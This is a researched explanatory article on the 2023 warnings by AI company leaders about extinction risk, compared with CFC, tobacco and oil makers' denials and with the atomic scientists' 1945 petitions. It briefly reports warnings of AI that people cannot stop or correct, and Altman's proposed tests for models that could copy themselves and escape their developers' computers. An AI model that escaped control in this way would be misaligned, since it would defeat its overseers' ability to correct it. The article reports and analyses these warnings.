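# Technology makers who warn that their own product could be catastrophic: the AI warnings of 2023 and their effect on governments

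## What did AI company leaders say in 2023, and how had the same warning been received before?

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), signed a public statement that the technology carried a risk of human extinction. Two weeks earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, had asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Manufacturers rarely speak of their own products this way. The makers of cigarettes, fossil fuels and the CFC gases that thin the ozone layer spent years disputing the evidence of harm.

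People have argued since 2023 about the effect of the AI warnings, particularly whether they moved governments that had largely ignored the same message from others. They have also argued about the companies' motives, since a company might gain from rules that burden its competitors more, or from a reputation for building something immensely powerful. Both arguments depend on who said what and when, and the record starts well before 2023.

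### Makers, outside advocates and the agenda

A maker's warning is a public statement, by people who build or sell a technology, that it could cause catastrophic harm. Makers include company heads, engineers and other staff, people who helped build a product and have since left, and scientists whose research underlies the products, whether or not they draw a company salary. Their positions differ. A chief executive can change what the company does and usually profits when it prospers, while an employee who speaks up may lose a job and a scientist who has resigned has no employer to protect. An outside advocate is a person or group that warns about a technology without building or selling it.

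Agenda-setting is the process by which governments come to take up an issue, as distinct from what they decide about it. A Senate hearing or a summit of ministers shows that an issue has reached the agenda. A warning can put an issue on the agenda without leading to a law.

### The warning before 2023

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly, and that people might then be unable to stop or correct it. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned the same year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called AI perhaps our "biggest existential threat". Time later quoted that phrase alongside the misgivings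 of Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates. *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (InformationWeek, 2015) counted three such warnings from leading technical figures in a few months.

One of the best-known replies came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him making the comparison again: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

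Ng's joke rested on an argument about timing. He accepted that Mars might have too many people in some hundreds of years, once humans had colonised it, and that somebody would then have to deal with the problem. He also had a technical reason to think that machines were a long way from human intelligence. He pointed out that translation systems had by then read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He took this to mean that the machines worked differently from the human brain. This was a fair point about the systems of 2015, but it justified doing nothing only if centuries really did remain, and Ng's only evidence for that was the weakness of those systems. The danger he did take seriously was unemployment.

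Others objected that the warnings themselves did harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, ran an annual "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. In December 2015 ITIF (2015) included "alarmists" who foresaw an AI apocalypse among its ten nominees, alongside states that had banned red-light cameras and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling. The alarmists won a month-long public vote with 27 percent. The result is weak evidence of public opinion, since ITIF picked the candidates and anyone could vote.

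Its president, Robert Atkinson, said in the announcement by ITIF (2016) that he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. He objected to the warnings because he feared that talk of doomsday "spooks policymakers and the public" and would erode support for research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on an Association for Computing Machinery blog, called the award "dumb".

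The United States government considered the warning more carefully but also gave it little weight. In October 2016 a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy, because experts in industry expected general AI (a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) to be at least decades away. It also thought that work on present problems of safety, security and privacy was the best preparation for more remote ones. For an issue that needs a government's attention, such a polite judgement may matter more than a satirical prize.

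There were insiders both among those who gave the warning and among those who laughed at it. Ng was clearly one. Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, noted that he had taught machine learning at Stanford and helped to create Google Brain, Google's main deep-learning project. Musk was also an insider in a sense. Raw Story, in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), observed that he had just offered financial backing to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, and Atkinson himself remarked that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI.

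Computer scientists had also worried about the problem from early on. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines still, and that this would be good for humanity only if the machine stayed docile. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, co-wrote the 2014 newspaper article in which Hawking set out his concern. So the people warning in the 2010s had expertise, but they could not point to a product that millions of people had tried, or to a company that sold one and would put its name to the warning.

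### A question in the White House briefing room

The first part of that had changed by March 2023, but the old reaction persisted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, argued in Time magazine on 29 March that only an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest projects would be enough. Without one, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about this prediction at the White House press briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*).

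The official transcript, The American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records the exchange. Doocy began with an open letter in which a thousand prominent people had just asked for a pause in AI development. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" on AI risk was under way. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The transcript notes laughter, including hers. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked, and she returned to the comprehensive process. When he asked whether the president feared that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and a moment later she thanked him for the drama.

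In the same exchange, Jean-Pierre replied soberly to the question about the letter, which eminent people had signed, but the prediction of extinction, which came from one researcher at a small non-profit, drew laughter in the room. The difference may not mean much, since the reporters had been asking about baseball's opening day a few minutes earlier and Jean-Pierre was plainly amused by Doocy's delivery as well as by his subject.

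### March to May 2023

The letter that Doocy had mentioned came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Its web page is dated 22 March, although Jean-Pierre spoke on the 30th as if the letter were a day old. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories' requests to lawmakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability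 for harm. They named human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos as precedents for restraint.

The open letter was mostly a warning about AI makers, and only some of its signatories were makers themselves. Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped found the modern field, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Musk also signed. Few people at the leading laboratories did, as Kevin Roose of the New York Times later pointed out in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The letter did, however, cite OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them. It responded, "We agree. That point is now."

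The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but its proposal made little headway. Within days, the Future of Life Institute had to explain in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw systems already on the market. CIO Dive judged that the letter had fallen flat and reported that some executives found it vague. Even Gary Marcus, a committed signatory and a psychologist and AI entrepreneur at New York University, said that he took it "spiritually not literally".

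At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He had done as much as anyone to develop the neural networks on which chatbots depend. Electronic Specifier's *Dr Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI dangers as he quits Google* reports that he told the BBC the systems were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but that he thought they soon might be. He also expressed some regret about his life's work. *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, in Daily Times, quotes him as saying, "I console myself with the normal excuse," which was that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

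Hinton denied that he had resigned in protest, although many headlines presented his departure that way. DW, in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), reported that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" and thought the company had "acted very responsibly". He was 75 and said that his age had played a part. So his resignation reveals less about Google's conduct than the coverage implied, and he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger scientist would have. The Associated Press, in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), remarked that sounding the alarm about AI had become a popular pastime, with Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger all taking part, but that insiders' concerns were "attracting particular attention".

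### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, beside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The fullest account is the rush transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. In his opening statement, Altman said government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models, and suggested that the United States consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold.

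The details came out in questions. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules that they would make. Altman named three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- Models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release. His example was a model that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", in the wording of SecurityWeek, which means that it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
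- Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit compliance.

He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He would have preferred to draw it by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Smaller companies, academic researchers and open-source projects would fall below the line. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, whenever that might come, and not for the models of the day. Licensing would therefore have left OpenAI's existing products largely unaffected, and the burden would have fallen on future systems, including its own.

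Altman was much less forthcoming about catastrophe. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, read out a sentence Altman had written years earlier, saying that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman gave an optimistic answer about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus told the committee that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", adding, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

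Altman did not repeat the claim about humanity's existence in that exchange. The statement about extinction came two weeks after the hearing, and anyone who remembers a chief executive warning Congress of extinction that day is confusing the two. Altman made a fairly specific request for regulation but was vague about the danger that would justify it.

The industry was also divided over regulation. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so. Graham found this hard to believe from a company that agreed the technology was transformative. Altman's support for regulation had limits too. Later that month, CIO Dive reported, he said in Europe that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if regulation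 there went too far, and took it back two days later. When he testified again in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a single 22-word sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

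The company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed, as did Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bengio, a university researcher. Many signatories had no stake in the industry, among them a member of Congress, a former United Nations disarmament chief and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The organisers said that they had verified the signatures by email or personal contact.

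Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign the extinction statement. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but had long said publicly that such fears were overblown. The organisers pointed out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders were missing. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. A missing name may mean only that nobody asked or that a lawyer said no, but LeCun's absence reflected real disagreement, and he was as much a maker of AI as anyone who signed.

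The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this. Researchers who worry in private but expect their colleagues to laugh have good reason to keep quiet, so a laboratory full of them will look untroubled from outside. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only a handful of "doomers", and he wanted to correct it. His diagnosis is plausible after years of Mars jokes and Luddite prizes, although it rests largely on his own account of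 what people had told him. The way the signatures were gathered is consistent with it. The center first showed the sentence to a few eminent scientists, including Hinton, and it later reached the big laboratories, where employees began to sign.

The text is short for the same reason. Hendrycks said that the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message and divided people who disagreed about remedies. As a result, signing committed nobody to anything. The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about, and a person who wanted licences for future models could sign it as comfortably as one who wanted to stop building them. Hardly anyone senior at the leading laboratories had agreed in March when the Future of Life Institute asked the laboratories to give something up, but three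 of their chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, which asked only for their names.

Many onlookers found it remarkable who had signed the statement. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "without precedent" in remarks reported by IT Brew in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*. She asked when anyone had heard technology entrepreneurs tell the public that their own work could wipe out the human race. She said they continued that work anyway because of competitive pressure.

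## How did the makers of CFCs, cigarettes and fossil fuels respond to evidence against their products?

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cigarettes and fossil fuels all publicly disputed the evidence against their products, but they differed in how much they knew. Tobacco executives had memos from their own lawyers that contradicted their advertisements, whereas CFC makers spent a decade disputing a forecast that nobody had yet confirmed by measurement. This difference is relevant to the AI warnings of 2023, which were also forecasts.

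### CFCs: ten years of arguing with a forecast

Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans and refrigerators because the gases are stable and do not burn. Because nothing destroys them near the ground, they eventually drift up into the stratosphere. According to Science News' *Freon*, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in a 1974 publication that ultraviolet light there breaks the gases apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in a second reaction, which leaves the chlorine free to destroy more ozone. Rowland predicted that one chlorine atom could remove thousands of ozone molecules this way. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

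DuPont, the American chemical company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, at once dismissed the idea that they deplete ozone. Multinational Monitor (1990) quotes one of its vice presidents, Raymond McCarthy, telling Congress in 1974 that the idea was "purely speculative". In an advertisement in the New York Times on 30 June 1975, the company promised to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory a science fiction tale and a load of rubbish. Greenpeace (1997) collected these remarks to illustrate a corporate strategy of denial and delay, so the selection is hostile. The promise is consistent with the chairman's remarks, since a company risks little by promising to act on a theory it expects to fail. DuPont also left itself to decide what counted as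 reputable evidence.

Some of DuPont's customers acted sooner. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology on the New Jersey Institute of Technology's website, records that Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned them in sprays the same month. Johnson Wax could keep selling polish with a different propellant, so giving up CFCs cost it much less than it would have cost a CFC manufacturer.

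For a while, there were reasonable scientific grounds for waiting. A 1970s trade article, which Perfumer & Flavorist (2016) has put online, cited new work on chlorine chemistry that seemed to cut the chain reaction short, and noted that the National Academy of Sciences had delayed its own report to take account of it. Ozone levels also vary so much naturally that a small loss would be hard to detect. The article conceded that none of this refuted the theory. The Academy's report, published in September 1976, supported Molina and Rowland but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and in 1978 they banned CFCs in most aerosols, four years after the original paper.

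Other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and foam, continued. In 1979 DuPont stated that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion and that all the figures were based on uncertain projections, which was accurate at the time. In 1980, by Greenpeace's account, the company initiated the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of CFC producers and users that lobbied against further controls. Its members argued that the science was unsettled and that the United States should not restrict itself while other countries kept producing. They could still argue this in March 1985, when governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set no limits on CFCs. President Reagan sent it to the Senate that September (Reagan Library, 2024). By then British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont changed its position between 1986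 and 1988, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set the first binding international cuts, thirteen years after the forecast.

The CFC makers resisted a theory that turned out to be right, and some of them insulted the people who proposed it. The evidence against them is mostly what they said in public, and it does not show that they privately believed the theory. Their conduct before 1985 therefore fits the label "manufactured doubt" less well than people often assume, because the term means an industry's deliberate effort to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled.

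### Cigarettes: what the lawyers wrote and what the executives swore

In 1950, researchers published strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953 to plan a joint response, and the next day they met the public relations specialist John W. Hill. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them it would be better to support science than to shun it.

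The cigarette makers began with an advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers in January 1954. The American documentary series Frontline has the full text on its website, under the title *A Frank Statement*. The signatories, who included the presidents of Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, said there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer and that eminent scientists doubted the recent experiments on mice. They also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to pay for research through a new industry committee under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", and to cooperate with those who safeguarded public health.

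A reader in 1954 could have taken this for caution. A 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, about the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking is harder to excuse. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," he wrote, and he concluded that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. He hoped that research would clear cigarette smoke of causing cancer but thought the odds were "greatly against success". Frontline's commentary credits him with admitting outright that cigarettes cause lung cancer. That is a slight overstatement, because he attributed the finding to the Surgeon General's committee and added that the industry challenged it. He stated that nicotine is addictive as his own view.

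Six years later, someone at the same company wrote the now famous line "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 proposal for advertisements to counter anti-smoking campaigners, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The unnamed writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described nearly twenty years of practice as a "holding strategy" in a memo that SourceWatch also quotes. He wrote that the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". The federal government later cited the memo in its lawsuit against the companies.

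On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. All seven said that nicotine was not addictive, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998). Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* includes the transcript, in which William Campbell of Philip Morris compared smoking with drinking coffee and pointed out that more than 40 million Americans had quit. James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds asked whether the committee would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked a cigarette or with one who had just taken heroin. Both men defined addiction as intoxication or an inability to stop, and denied that smoking met that definition. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also said that the data "does not convince me that smoking causes death", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny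 Smoking Kills* (1994). Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson denied that nicotine was addictive even though his company's general counsel had written in 1963 that it was.

Several tobacco chiefs conceded the point under oath in January 1998, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026). In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, held the major companies liable under civil racketeering law. She wrote that for fifty years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed these until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Congress had required a mild warning on packs in 1965, but it did not give the Food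 and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009, fifty-five years after the 1954 advertisement. By then, Philip Morris supported the change.

### Fossil fuels: forecasts that came true

The oil industry's private knowledge of global warming included numerical projections, which researchers have been able to check. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (Science, January 2023), covers 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Seven internal memos and five published papers contained a total of sixteen projections of future temperature, so the company did not keep all of this work secret. Company scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the rest from other researchers.

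Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in two ways. The simpler comparison was the rate of warming per decade. A forecaster can get that right by luck, however, by overestimating emissions and underestimating how strongly the climate responds to them. So the second comparison used a quantity called the implied transient climate response:

3.7 × (change in temperature) ÷ (change in radiative forcing)

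Radiative forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity traps in the climate system, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result of the calculation is the warming a model implies for each doubling. The researchers counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 95 percent level.

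On the rate of warming, ten of the sixteen projections passed, or 63 percent. Some documents contained high, middle and low versions of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each set once, ten of twelve passed, or 83 percent. News reports repeated this range as "63 to 83%." The second comparison gave 75 percent either way. On average, the company's scientists had expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, and independent scientists of the period had expected 0.19°C. The oldest projection, from 1977, was the least accurate and predicted too much warming.

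Executives' public statements did not match these forecasts. An internal Exxon memo of 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". Rex Tillerson, his successor, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In Exxon's 1982 projection, the difference is about 1.3°C of warming.

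There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Two of its three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against the oil companies and testified at official hearings on climate denial, which they disclose. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it concealed what it knew about global warming. A more basic objection is that a manager who read the forecasts in 1982 couldn't yet know they were accurate, and could reasonably have been unsure. Supran and colleagues have a good reply. The company's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as independent researchers did, and their range of outcomes ruled out zero warming. Managers could reasonably doubt how much warming there would be, but their own experts had given them no reason to think there might be none.

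Oil, coal, car and other firms also denied the science collectively through the Global Climate Coalition, which they formed in 1989. It lobbied against binding limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the coalition's own scientific advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, and that the coalition had left their rebuttal of the sceptics' favourite theories out of the final document. In 1997, twenty years after Exxon's managers received their first briefing, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it.

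### How manufactured doubt works, and why it paid

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compared five industries and organisations to list the tactics they shared. The histories above suggest a shorter list of four.

- **Fund friendly research.** The tobacco companies kept the promise of 1954 to pay for science, but their lawyers took part in choosing the projects, a practice that *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association, documents from leaked files. A company can support perfectly sound research on other causes of a disease and still leave the public with the impression that the cause is a mystery.
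- **Demand certainty.** In 2000 Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to justify "drastic measures". Science rarely offers certainty about the future, so a company that demands it can go on doing so indefinitely.
- **Attack the critics.** A writer in the trade magazine Aerosol Age implied that Molina and Rowland were agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, according to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, published by an environmental campaign group. Raymond mocked "prophets of doom" who, he said, had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Exxon's scientists had told their managers at the time to expect the reverse.
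- **Stress the cost of action.** In January 1990, by which time it had accepted that CFCs must go, DuPont testified that a faster phase-out would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such predictions. Johnston told Waxman's committee that the real issue was whether the government meant to bring back prohibition.

These arguments can be made honestly. Independent scientists also ask for more evidence, and regulation does cost money. But the tobacco and oil companies were wrong to use these arguments against conclusions their own staff had reached.

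A company can profit from such an argument without winning it, because governments normally leave a product on sale until somebody proves that it does harm. If the company earns a steady profit from the product and expects a ban eventually, each year of delay is worth a year's profit, and a public relations campaign costs a small fraction of that. Yeaman had this calculation in mind when he wrote of preserving the industry's "present earnings position".

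The companies could also delay because the victims were many and scattered. A smoker falls ill decades after the first cigarette, and some people who never smoked also get lung cancer, so a doctor cannot be certain that tobacco caused a particular case. Nobody can trace a skin cancer to a particular spray can, or a flood to a particular refinery. The evidence in all three cases was statistical, which made it easy to dispute in front of people who do not work with statistics.

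The tobacco companies were especially worried about liability. Yeaman feared a jury would reason that a seller who had known of the danger should have made the product safe. An admission would have strengthened the case of every customer who had already fallen ill. Liability was still a problem in 1997, when the companies were negotiating a national settlement and Senator Orrin Hatch wanted their executives to say that nicotine was addictive. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* noted that such testimony would raise "thorny legal issues".

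But Yeaman also saw that a warning could protect a company. Cigarette makers had won almost every case that reached judgment by arguing that smokers knew the risk and accepted it, so he suggested that the industry put a voluntary warning on the pack to secure that defence. The industry did not do so, but it later used similar reasoning in court. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor described the companies' newer argument that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. A manufacturer can therefore have selfish reasons to warn people as well as to deny the danger, so the AI executives' warning is not enough to show that they were disinterested.

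### Why AI companies were in a different position in 2023

The AI companies had much less to defend, and their hopes rested on future models. When Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, ChatGPT was six months old and OpenAI was losing money. By contrast, cigarettes had been on sale for generations before 1954, and DuPont had factories equipped to make Freon.

The AI executives were also warning of a harm that had not happened, so nobody could sue over it. A tobacco executive who admitted that smoking causes cancer helped people who already had cancer to sue. The sentence about extinction that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed had no such plaintiffs to help, and it did not link the danger to any particular product.

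This cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont faced a forecast too. In 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and nobody could have sued DuPont for it, yet its executives called the theory speculation and rubbish. DuPont had an established product to defend, whereas several founders of AI companies had worried about AI before they had a company. Altman wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, named AI as his number one risk for the century in an interview the following year. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, said that concern about safety was a main reason for starting a new company, although they have an interest in saying so. People who have said such things for years would find it awkward to deny them later, and many of the researchers they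 hired shared the worry.

When people said that AI was already doing harm, the companies behaved much more like ordinary manufacturers. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Altman withdrew ChatGPT from the country for a few weeks but said he thought the company was following all privacy laws. When Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, signed the extinction statement, his company was fighting lawsuits from Getty Images and a group of artists, who said it had copied their pictures to train its image generator. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. The company denied responsibility and argued in court that he had misused the product.

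Defendants are entitled to contest a claim, and the law on training data was unsettled in 2023, so a company that defended itself in court was not necessarily manufacturing doubt. But each of these disputes involved a product already on sale and an identifiable person or authority with a grievance, and in each the company conceded much less than its leaders had conceded about the risk of extinction. The history of the older industries would lead us to expect this. It also suggests that AI companies will become more reluctant to admit harm as they come to depend on established products and face more people who say those products have injured them.

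## Have the people behind a technology warned about it before?

Scientists and company founders had warned about their own technologies several times before 2023. Physicists who built the atomic bomb issued a warning in 1945, but it never reached the president. Molecular biologists warned about their work in 1974, and research halted around the world within months. A computer scientist issued a warning in 2000, as did the founders of robotics and AI companies in 2017. Biologists issued another in December 2024.

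### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 seven scientists working on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, wrote a secret report urging the American government not to drop it on Japan without warning. They worked at the University of Chicago and were led by the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make the country safe, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

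In the 1945 Franck Report, scientists working on the atomic bomb proposed that the United States first show it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The country could then seek a treaty under which international inspectors would ration uranium or account for every pound mined. If a treaty seemed hopeless, they wrote, the country should delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would immediately start the arms race.

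Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. On 16 June, four other scientists on the project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although they claimed no special competence in politics. Five days later, the committee advising on the bomb sided with them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The makers of the bomb disagreed among themselves, as AI researchers did in 2023, and officials could choose which of them to believe.

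Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, tried again in July. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and written the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on a bomb. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

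The signers risked their careers. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents that Groves had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser on 4 July, looking for evidence against Szilard. Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but is an inference. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to do that work.

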